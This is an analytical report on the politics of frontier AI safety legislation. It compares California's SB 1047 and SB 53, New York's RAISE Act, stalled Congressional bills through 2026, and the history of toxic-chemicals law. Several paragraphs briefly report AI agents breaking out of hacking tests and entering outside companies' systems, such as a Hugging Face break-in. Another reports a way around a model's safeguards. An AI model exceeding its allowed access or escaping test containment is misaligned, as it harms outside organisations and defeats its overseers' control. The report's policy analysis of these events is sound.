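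| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Mass casualties, or in some cases $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| How the harm happens | Weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by a barely supervised model, or something comparable | Weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes by an unsupervised model, or escape from control |
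| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
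| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Cloud companies | Must check customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | No requirement |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Existing agencies |
| Largest fine on a developer | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

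The definition of harm changed little between the two bills. Both covered weapons, cyberattacks and crimes committed by a model that nobody was properly supervising. SB 53 dropped the vague category of comparable harms but added escape from human control, which made its definition broader in one respect.

The maximum fine shrank far more. For a model that cost $200 million in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation that caused harm and up to $60 million for a repeat. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million.

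The supposed cause of the problem arguably changed too, from unsafe models in SB 1047 to secrecy in much of SB 53. The expert report compared AI with tobacco, whose makers had hidden what they knew. But SB 1047 already provided for published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster for researchers. The report gave a new justification for these parts, which SB 53 kept while dropping most of the rest. SB 53 also added duties, such as regularly sending the state a summary of the risks from models that a company uses only internally.

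Newsom's stated reason for the veto does not explain why he later signed SB 53. The new law still covers models based on computing power, and it adds a test of company revenue, which has even less to do with how dangerous a model is. The legislature conceded in the text that smaller companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in future. Business groups used Newsom's own argument against the bill and quoted the expert report's warning that small developers can build risky models. He may have changed his mind about thresholds, but a simpler explanation is that he could accept a crude threshold once the duties attached to it were light.

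The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed further cuts that Wiener had made to SB 53 by September to meet opponents' concerns. He had removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, reduced the maximum fine from $10 million, and taken contractors out of the whistleblower protections. The Senate's 37 to 0 vote is weak evidence of support for the final law, because it came before he added the main transparency rules.

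Of the three hypotheses, the ready-solution hypothesis explains most of SB 53's text, since the law's main parts had existed since 2024 and Newsom credited SB 1047 with magnifying the debate about AI's dangers. A change in national politics gives some support to the separate-development hypothesis. In 2024 Newsom had pointed to federal work on AI safety as one reason to reject SB 1047. By the time SB 53 reached him, President Trump had rescinded the Biden administration's main order on AI. This gave a Democratic governor more reason to act alone, though nobody has shown that it affected Newsom's decision.

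### What does a number of deaths settle?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident and happen in one of the three ways in the table. The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the size of the harm and these three ways as alternatives, but the law requires harm of that size that happens in one of those ways.

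Suppose three legislators are considering this text. One fears that terrorists will use a model to make a virus, and wants companies to block dangerous questions. Another thinks training can give a model goals of its own. The third worries that a careless company's software agent will shut down a power grid. They have different causal stories, would blame different people, and probably could not agree on what makes AI dangerous. But they all think more than 50 deaths would be a catastrophe, and each can find the feared cause on the list. A fourth legislator, who thinks all of this is science fiction, may accept the definition because it excludes most of what companies do.

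Lawmakers who specify a number of deaths also don't have to define words such as "catastrophic" or "mass casualties", which lawyers could argue over for years. A number is easier to apply because people can count deaths without having to explain what went wrong.

A few invented incidents show where the line falls:

- A cyberattack seriously injures 40 people and does $900 million in damage. It falls below both limits, so it is not a catastrophe under the law.
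- Ten unrelated attacks kill 30 people each. Three hundred people are dead, but no single incident counts.
- A model's actions cause a panic that wipes $5 billion off share prices. This does not count, because the law excludes losses in the value of shares.
- A model escapes its developer's control and causes an accident that kills 51 people. This counts.

Nothing in the debate made 50 people the obvious threshold. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version of SB 53 that set it at 100. Wiener halved the number while weakening much of the rest of the bill, which suggests that the number was easier to change than the duties attached to it.

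The law does not set a probability at which the risk of a catastrophe becomes "material". One developer might put the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people at one in 100, which amounts to ten expected deaths. Another might put it at one in 100,000, or one expected death for every hundred such models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York's original bill used a narrower test, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. That difference in wording could matter much more than the difference between thresholds of 50 and 100 deaths.

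The law also does not set a level of safety that developers must reach. It requires large developers to describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then to do what they described. The legislators who disagreed about causes therefore left that question to the companies, each of which can answer it differently.

### New York borrows California's text

Two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Both chambers passed it on 12 June 2025, before California passed SB 53. A California Assembly committee found that the two bills defined risks and incidents similarly, but New York's was stricter. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

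Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill for six months. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her counterproposal as a complete rewrite. Legislators at first rejected it, then won back some of what she had removed. On 19 December, Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in the next session, as New York governors can do. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her complaint that the original would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

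The agreed changes brought the act close to California's law. They lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline. They created a state office to receive companies' reports, an office California does not have. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that a bill to make the changes followed on 6 January 2026. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the expected start date and warns that the US Department of Justice might challenge the act.

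New York gives the ready-solution hypothesis its clearest support among the American cases. Between June and December, California enacted a text that Hochul could use, but New York's politicians did not hold an inquiry or develop a new account of the danger. The hypothesis fits the earlier stage less well, because Gounardes and Bores had persuaded the legislature to pass a stricter bill without her.

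### What predicts state AI laws?

Such borrowing seems to be common. ACLU and CNTR (2026) used computational methods to compare 1,804 state and federal bills, and found that legislators often reuse and refine each other's language. It may also be fairly new. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs that states were following their neighbours between 2018 and 2022. Parinandi said in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025) that the team had found none, but expected more copying in the years ahead.

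Their study also tested what made states more likely to adopt AI policies. States adopted fewer when unemployment or inflation was high, perhaps because legislators feared seeming indifferent to jobs. Democratic control of the state government made adoption more likely. In more than 1,700 individual votes across 32 roll calls, Democrats and liberals supported consumer protection bills more, while votes on bills to promote the industry had no clear party pattern. AI votes at first divided the parties less than the average vote did, but by 2022 they divided them more.

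*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examines 385 more recent bills. States tended to introduce many AI bills if they had either a young population and Democratic-leaning voters, or high incomes and a Democratic governor. California and New York have all four characteristics. But the study measured how many bills legislators introduced, which is a poor guide to how many become law.

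These findings help explain why the first frontier laws came from California and New York rather than a state like West Virginia. They cannot explain why California rejected one bill in 2024 and adopted another in 2025, because the state was just as rich, young and Democratic in both years. Most of the bills these studies covered also had nothing to do with catastrophe. Parinandi thought states were treating AI as a fairly normal policy problem.

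That was still largely true in 2026. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that state policymakers gave frontier models more scrutiny after the first laws passed. But companion chatbots drew the most bills, more than 100, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). By mid-year, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control had enacted laws on them or something similar. Both parties may have taken up the subject so quickly because a child harmed by a chatbot is an identifiable victim with an obvious company to blame.

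### Did industry acceptance decide the outcome?

A rival explanation is that frontier laws pass when the companies they regulate can accept them, and that problems and proposals matter little. A change of position by American producers had helped to bring about the ozone treaty, and the history of SB 1047 and SB 53 looks similar. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which failed, but none of them appears on the Assembly committee's list of registered opponents of SB 53, which passed.

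SB 53 also required little that the leading companies were not already doing. In its letter of support, Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. It contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The law requires little change from such a company and puts the same duties on competitors that might otherwise cut back on safety. New York's rewrite was attractive for a similar reason, since a company that complied with California's law would have to do little more.

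The explanation has weaknesses, though. Anthropic had cautiously supported SB 1047 too, so its support cannot explain why the two bills had different outcomes. Trade groups had become less hostile, but they had not consented to SB 53. Several still opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which had thanked Newsom in CalChamber (2024) for vetoing SB 1047, wanted more changes before it would drop its opposition. Both houses of the California legislature had also passed SB 1047 despite the lobbying, so if industry had a veto, it worked only through the governor.

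Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a company that expects some law to pass has good reason to stop opposing legislation and ask for a mild law. Wiener had already shown that he could get a strict bill through the legislature, and Newsom had promised to keep working on the subject.

The EU's law is the hardest to explain this way. In June 2023 more than 150 executives of European companies signed an open letter against Parliament's version of the AI Act, and the governments of three of the largest member states later raised similar objections. Negotiators made concessions, including a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply, but kept binding duties and large fines. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025 but still has to obey the Act.

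## Why had the US Congress passed no frontier AI safety law by December 2026?

Congress has had two chances to legislate on frontier AI. The first came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and had passed by the end of 2024. The second came in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests and people who had worked at a leading developer warned that AI might kill everyone. Congress had not used either chance to pass a law by early December, but it may still use the second, because Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027.

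Congress passed the Take It Down Act in spring 2025 with only two House members voting against it, so general gridlock does not fully explain the lack of a frontier AI safety law. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Unlike the publication of these images, catastrophic AI risk had no identifiable victims yet, and the bills addressing it offered several competing remedies rather than one obvious one.

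### Hearings and forums, 2023–24

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried something close to the textbook order of studying a problem before drafting policy. In autumn 2023 he held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where senators heard from company heads, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. He and three colleagues published a roadmap in May 2024. Its priorities were innovation, national security and limiting AI's harm to workers and cybersecurity, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). The roadmap contained no bill. The senators left the drafting to the existing committees, less than six months before the next election.

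Senators had made a few proposals. John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill in November 2023 that the Commerce Committee approved the following summer, but the full Senate never voted on it. The bill mainly covered how organisations use AI, for example to run critical infrastructure, and would have done little about frontier models. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the government to license developers, but in 2023 they published only a short outline of their plan.

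President Biden's October 2023 executive order also made a statute seem less urgent. It required developers to tell the government about their safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but California's law and a later federal bill used the same threshold.

This first failure fits two of the hypotheses about equally well. The forums never produced a shared account of the harm, which fits the view that the problem must be defined first. Senators also spent the period of greatest attention studying the subject and had no finished frontier AI bill when it ended, which fits Kingdon's view that a policy must be ready when attention arrives.

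### The break-ins and the warnings

The second opening began with a series of incidents. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the restriction later that month. In July the AI company Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had hacked it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the agent ran on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, and had broken out of a test of its hacking ability. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its own models had entered outside systems during tests, and described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

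On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that within days dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI.

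Coxon's post seems to have moved more members than the Hugging Face break-in did, possibly because he was an insider acting against his own financial interest, which made him a credible problem broker. But Congress is normally away in August, so members had little chance to respond collectively to the summer incidents before September. Anthropic's last disclosure also came the day after Coxon's post, so their effects are hard to separate.

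Members saw different problems in these events. Coxon was talking about human extinction. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that the recent hacking had "removed lingering doubts" about AI agents' ability to damage the country's computer systems. An anonymous senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was simply wrong, but still thought Congress needed to understand AI better.

### Which bills existed before September?

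Most of the proposals that members promoted in September were older than Coxon's warning.

| Proposal | First text | Timing | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | September 2025 | A year before the warning | The Energy Department tests advanced models |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | 4 June 2026 | Three months before | Published safety plans and three years of preemption |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | Nearly seven weeks before | Safety plans, outside audits and emergency orders |
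| Lieu–Moran bill | 23 July 2026 | Nearly seven weeks before, but days after the Hugging Face news | A "kill switch" and federal shutdown orders |
| Senate duty-of-care talks | None published by 15 September | Under way during the surge | Developers show that they take reasonable precautions |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Announced in September | After the warning | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |

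The Obernolte–Trahan draft builds on the longest line of earlier legislation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) shows that they assembled it partly from older bipartisan bills, including one that would give the government's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis. Its definition of catastrophic risk used California's figures for casualties and damage.

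Seven weeks later the two members introduced the frontier part separately as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would also have to publish a safety plan and hire an independent auditor every year. For developers above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, a licensed outside organisation would continuously judge whether their precautions were good enough.

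The commerce secretary could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary found again that the danger remained. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting both the probability and the size of each. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If an assessor puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but if another assessor puts it at one in 20, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. The sponsors could agree on this test without agreeing on how dangerous AI is,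 because they left that estimate to other people.

The July break-in came too late to inspire the FRONTIER Act, but it gave the sponsors a new argument. In a statement from Rep. Trahan's office, the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited that week's escape as the kind of incident the bill would bring into the open. This was problem-led coupling much as Kingdon described it. The break-in may also have changed the bill's text. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the deadline for reporting an incident fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours in July. New York's law also sets 72 hours, though, so the sponsors may have borrowed the figure.

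Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, may have written their bill in response to the break-in. It would require the most powerful models to have a shutdown mechanism and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusal. The idea of a shutdown mechanism was in California's vetoed 2024 bill, and Lieu and Moran let one of the department's agencies decide which companies, models and incidents their rules would cover. That makes a bill quicker to write, but nobody outside the two offices knows when they began writing it.

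The duty-of-care proposal was still under negotiation in mid-September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described a plan under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The plan was probably part of the talks between Thune, by now the majority leader, and Klobuchar, whose new bill built on their old one.

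Kingdon's account mostly fits what happened in September. When attention rose, members of Congress turned to proposals they already had. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the warnings had "breathed new life" into existing bipartisan proposals. The main exception was the call to pause AI, though that idea was also several years old.

### Refusal at the top

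None of these bills had enough support to pass. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found neither party united behind a plan. Speaker Mike Johnson said the talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated. He also said the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

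The calendar helped them, because when Solender wrote on 11 September, the House had four working days left before a recess that would last until after the election. Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres. In the Senate, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, saw no solution close to a vote, and several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly lunch.

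But not all Republicans were opposed. Hawley was demanding a vote on his own bill, and Thune was still negotiating his. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax", although he wanted the industry to write the first rules. Johnson and Trump also planned to summon AI company leaders to the White House.

The administration could argue that it didn't need a new law. It had already restricted Anthropic's models under export rules, and in June Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Hawley thought officials were informally doing some of what his bill would require, and he wanted to make sure they continued. The government's existing powers may have weakened the case for legislation, as the NIH guidelines did for recombinant DNA. Some critics on the left also preferred existing law, as Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued in *Congressional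 Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*.

### Preemption and its changing reasons

Federal preemption of state AI laws has been the most persistent remedy in this debate, although its supporters have offered it for several different problems. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters presented this provision as a fix for a patchwork of state rules and as a way to stay ahead of China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

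Republican leaders then tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill and failed again. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Thune calling it "controversial" and describing both sides as dug in. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from some states. In the order, he also objected that a Colorado law on discrimination might force models to give false answers. An executive order can't override state law by itself, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

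By June 2026, preemption was part of a bill about catastrophic AI risk. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have blocked for three years state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause to the subjects the FRONTIER Act itself would regulate: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports.

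This history looks like solution-led coupling, because the remedy, preemption, stayed much the same while the stated problem changed from the cost of complying with many laws to biased models and then to catastrophe. Preemption may instead be a concession to win Republican support for safety duties. Rep. Obernolte may also sincerely want both preemption and safety duties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by his office, presents one national standard as a way both to protect the public and to prevent a patchwork of laws.

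If preemption was a concession meant to win support, it had won little by autumn. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Steve Scalise, the second-ranking House Republican, supported preemption but looked to another Republican, the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, for a bill. On the other side, the draft lost the support of the main union federation, the ACLU and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety. A House Democratic commission led by Lieu and two colleagues said on the day the draft came out that they could not support it.

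Many of these opponents wanted stronger rules on frontier AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it too weak to justify overriding the states. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt at a federal framework so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. It would have welcomed a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. As with the oil spill bills, people who broadly agreed about the danger disagreed about how much to leave to the states.

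### A fight over which committee should decide

Another route, according to punctuated equilibrium theory, is to move the subject to a new venue. Several Democrats proposed one. In September, Senator Ruben Gallego called for a bipartisan select committee on AI, which Lieu had already suggested privately to House Democratic leaders. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reported a similar call from Senator Ben Ray Luján at the end of the month.

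The election made the question more pressing. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates for majority leader, asking them to consider a select committee "that has the power and resources" to keep up with AI (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the post, proposed a committee with members from both chambers because AI concerned every standing committee in the Senate. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wanted one modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

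Baumgartner and Jones would expect the existing committees to resist, and Solender found some members privately annoyed that a new panel might take over their subjects. But most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support. The anonymous Democrat who disagreed with Coxon also liked it, thinking it would be a waste to have staff learn a great deal about AI when a select committee could do the work for them. That reason fits the theory badly. If many members share it, a new committee could leave fewer people in Congress paying attention to AI, which in the theory's terms would replace a wide search for problems with a narrow one.

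What the proposals would change depends largely on whether the new committee could write bills, which isn't clear from the name "select committee". In 2007 House Democrats created a select committee on global warming that could hold hearings but not send legislation to the floor. The Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the climate bill that the House passed two years later, which then died in the Senate. The Senate's special committee on atomic energy, by contrast, produced McMahon's bill.

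The existing arrangement does create friction. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. But neither chamber had set up a new venue by early December, so whether one would overcome this friction is untested. The theory would gain support if a committee with real powers brought in new members and they produced a different law. If the existing committees pass the FRONTIER Act or Thune and Klobuchar's bill next year, a change of venue will have been unnecessary.

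### Four explanations

Members of Congress disagreed about the problem, but this mattered most when the person who disagreed could stop a bill. Johnson controlled what reached the House floor and did not think the danger warranted a law, so it made little difference how many other members were alarmed. Other members agreed enough to work on legislation. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act shared a definition of catastrophic risk with California, and Obernolte and Trahan could write a bill together although one emphasised American leadership and the other the threat to workers and security. Their co-sponsors came equally from the two parties.

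Disagreement over the solution is a better-supported explanation, because even people who wanted to act disagreed. In June, three months before Trump's "hoax" post, Lieu's commission rejected the Obernolte–Trahan draft as a basis for discussion. Lieu told reporters that in Congress "you have to build a consensus". Some remedies are also hard to combine, since a member who wants to ban superintelligence may see a bill requiring audits and reports as permission to build it. But disagreement doesn't fully explain the lack of a law, because House leaders could have forced a choice between competing bills and didn't try.

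Hostile politics explains well why no law passed in the autumn of 2026. The problem had attention and several worked-out proposals existed, but the Speaker and the president opposed them. The separate-development hypothesis predicts this outcome when the problem and policy streams are ready but the politics stream is not. Hostile politics is a less convincing explanation for 2023–24, when the president was sympathetic, the Senate leader had made AI a personal priority, and leading developers were asking for rules. Republicans controlled the House then, but no frontier bill got far enough for them to reject it.

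Company influence is harder to assess because the companies wanted different things. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders and Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. By September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted government rules and independent tests of new models. The ozone treaty and California's second bill had suggested that industry's position was important, but the federal case shows that leading developers can come to accept rules without Congress passing a law.

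The companies may still have influenced what Congress was considering. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) describes them as trying to set the terms of their own regulation while preparing to sell shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracted from existing dangers, such as AI in weapons. Wimbish and Dayen suspected that the companies were interested in slowing down because of their heavy losses rather than safety. None of this shows that the proposed rules were bad, since a company can have selfish reasons to support a good law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that only the modest state bills, which resembled existing industry practice, had become law, and offered them as a possible blueprint for Congress.

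Both sides spent money on the dispute over preemption, which had become a $150 million lobbying fight by late 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has donors who worry about AI safety, was defending state laws, while investors and technology executives were paying for campaigns against those laws. Neither side got what it wanted from Congress, so lobbying may have done more to produce a stalemate than a win for either side. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, gave money more weight and said he did not think Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it".

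The reasons differed between the two periods. In 2023–24 Congress had no finished frontier bill that looked likely to win a majority. In 2026 it had finished bills, but their supporters disagreed over preemption and their opponents controlled the floor. The disagreement was probably the more basic obstacle, because it would have remained even if Johnson had allowed a vote. A willing Speaker might, however, have negotiated a compromise.

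### January 2027

The election removed one of these obstacles. From 3 January, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor in both chambers. A spokesperson for Schumer promised comprehensive legislation and said Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs. Lieu had promised a House framework by the end of the year. He would present it to Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker.

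Democrats still can't pass a law alone. Even with 56 senators, the most Hickenlooper expected, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans, and 290 House members if everybody voted. Trump has not opposed every kind of government involvement. In June he was willing to discuss the public owning stakes in AI companies, an idea that Bernie Sanders also supports. He might sign a bill that he could present as his own, particularly one that included preemption, but preemption would bring back the argument that divided Democrats in June.

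The party's proposals have also moved further apart since September. Van Hollen wants mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and a ban on AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. Hickenlooper would consider such a ban. On 7 December Slotkin called for an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centres (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Two days of hearings could not reconcile this pause with the FRONTIER Act, which assumes that companies will keep building such models under supervision.

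Other subjects will compete for committee time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson 2026) lists planned investigations of Nvidia, data centres, surveillance and the administration's ties to technology companies. Jeffries has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging" inquiry into Nvidia. Some of these investigations could produce new support for AI legislation, but they could also leave the relevant committees little time to write it.

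There are a few signs of cooperation. Moran has joined two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, to start a House caucus on AI safety that will look for measures between doing nothing and banning AI. In September Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing, although Lieu's commission had rejected her draft. As of early December, though, Senate Democrats had not settled who would lead them, and no frontier bill had majority support. In 2027 Congress could pass a version of an existing bill, write a stricter one, or fail a third time.

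## What happens when a law passes without agreement on the problem?

If Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027, its members will probably still disagree about what makes AI dangerous. California's legislators also disagreed, and they still passed one. But a law can fail after it passes, because officials cannot enforce it or a court overturns their actions under it. For example, Congress meant the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 to deal with dangerous chemicals before they hurt anybody, yet for decades the government could not use it to ban asbestos.

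### Five years of bills on toxic chemicals

The act began in the textbook order, with a study of the problem before anyone wrote a bill. In 1970 the Council on Environmental Quality, a new White House advisory body, set out to study toxic chemicals. According to *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, a history published in 1977, the council had largely finished its findings by December 1970. President Nixon proposed legislation in February 1971, and the council published its report that April.

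The council found that industry was making more and more potentially toxic metals and synthetic chemicals, that many of them might be harmful, and that existing laws could not control them. Its main complaint was that pollution laws generally dealt with a chemical only after it had become a problem.

This defined the problem fairly clearly, and many people accepted that a law was needed. But the definition left open how many chemicals were dangerous and who should have to find out. The Senate wanted manufacturers to submit test results for nearly every new chemical 90 days before producing it. The House wanted this only for chemicals the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already listed as likely to be dangerous, so officials would have had to guess the risks of products they didn't yet know about.

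Both chambers passed toxic substances bills in 1972, but the House acted in the last week of the session, too late for negotiations. Both passed bills again in July 1973, and negotiators tried for more than a year to reconcile them but failed. In the memo *Toxic Substances Control Legislation*, EPA deputy administrator Quarles (1975) blamed two disputes, one over how to screen new chemicals and the other over when to use the new act instead of older laws. The four main bills of 1975 had all evolved from Nixon's bill.

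People could not agree on the cost either. Dow Chemical expected the Senate's 1975 bill to cost industry $2 billion a year, while the EPA expected $78.5 million to $141.5 million. Government auditors thought $100 million to $200 million was more plausible and pointed out that nobody had counted the benefits.

The chemical industry directly influenced the final text. In November 1975, a week after its representatives met White House budget officials, the Ford administration dropped its support for screening all new chemicals. *S. 3149* (Cannon, 1976), a White House file on the final bill, describes the House version as a compromise between three congressmen and the Manufacturing Chemists Association. House and Senate negotiators kept more of that version than of the Senate's. Manufacturers had to give notice of new chemicals, as the Senate wanted, but the EPA had to go to court if a manufacturer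 objected to a ban on its product.

Ford signed the act on 11 October 1976, after votes of 73 to 6 in the Senate and 360 to 35 in the House. The budget office had told him that Congress had passed so many other laws on toxic substances since 1971 that the original reason for the bill "no longer exists". It still recommended signing because important gaps remained.

### Why the asbestos ban failed

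The act let the EPA restrict a chemical already on sale if it posed an "unreasonable risk", but the agency had to use the least burdensome measure that would work. Congress left the term undefined because a House committee had decided that no definition could be precise enough. Tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market could stay there without safety tests.

The EPA chose asbestos as its test case because its dangers were well known. It announced its plans in 1979 and banned almost all uses in 1989. In October 1991 a federal appeals court threw out the ban. The judges objected that the agency had not put numbers on many of the ban's health benefits and had not properly compared it with milder measures. For the next 25 years, the EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same section.

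Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, uses internal EPA documents to dispute the conclusion of many officials, environmental groups and legislators that the act's cost-benefit test had made it unworkable. After lobbying by asbestos companies, White House budget officials held up the ban and made the EPA refer asbestos to the workplace safety agency. In its analysis, the EPA left out risks to the general population and assumed that protective equipment would reduce workers' exposure. Its officials also refused to put a monetary value on the deaths they did count. Rothschild finds that if the EPA had fully counted the benefits, they would have exceeded the costs.

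When Congress revised the act in 2016, Democrats' top priority was to stop the EPA from considering costs when it decided whether a risk was unreasonable. In return they accepted broad preemption of state rules. States had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards by then, and the industry wanted one federal standard. If Rothschild is right, Democrats gave up a great deal to repair the wrong part of the law. The EPA did use the revised act in March 2024 to ban the one type of asbestos still in use. But most of the reformers had agreed on why the old law failed, and agreement on a problem doesn't improve a law if the shared explanation is mistaken, as theirs seems to have been.

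### Weak agreement or industry bargaining?

Environmental Law Reporter's *From Microbes to Men* (1976) blamed the act's cumbersome procedures largely on the close balance of opposing forces in Congress. That balance could mean legislators disagreed about the danger or that the industry had enough allies to demand concessions.

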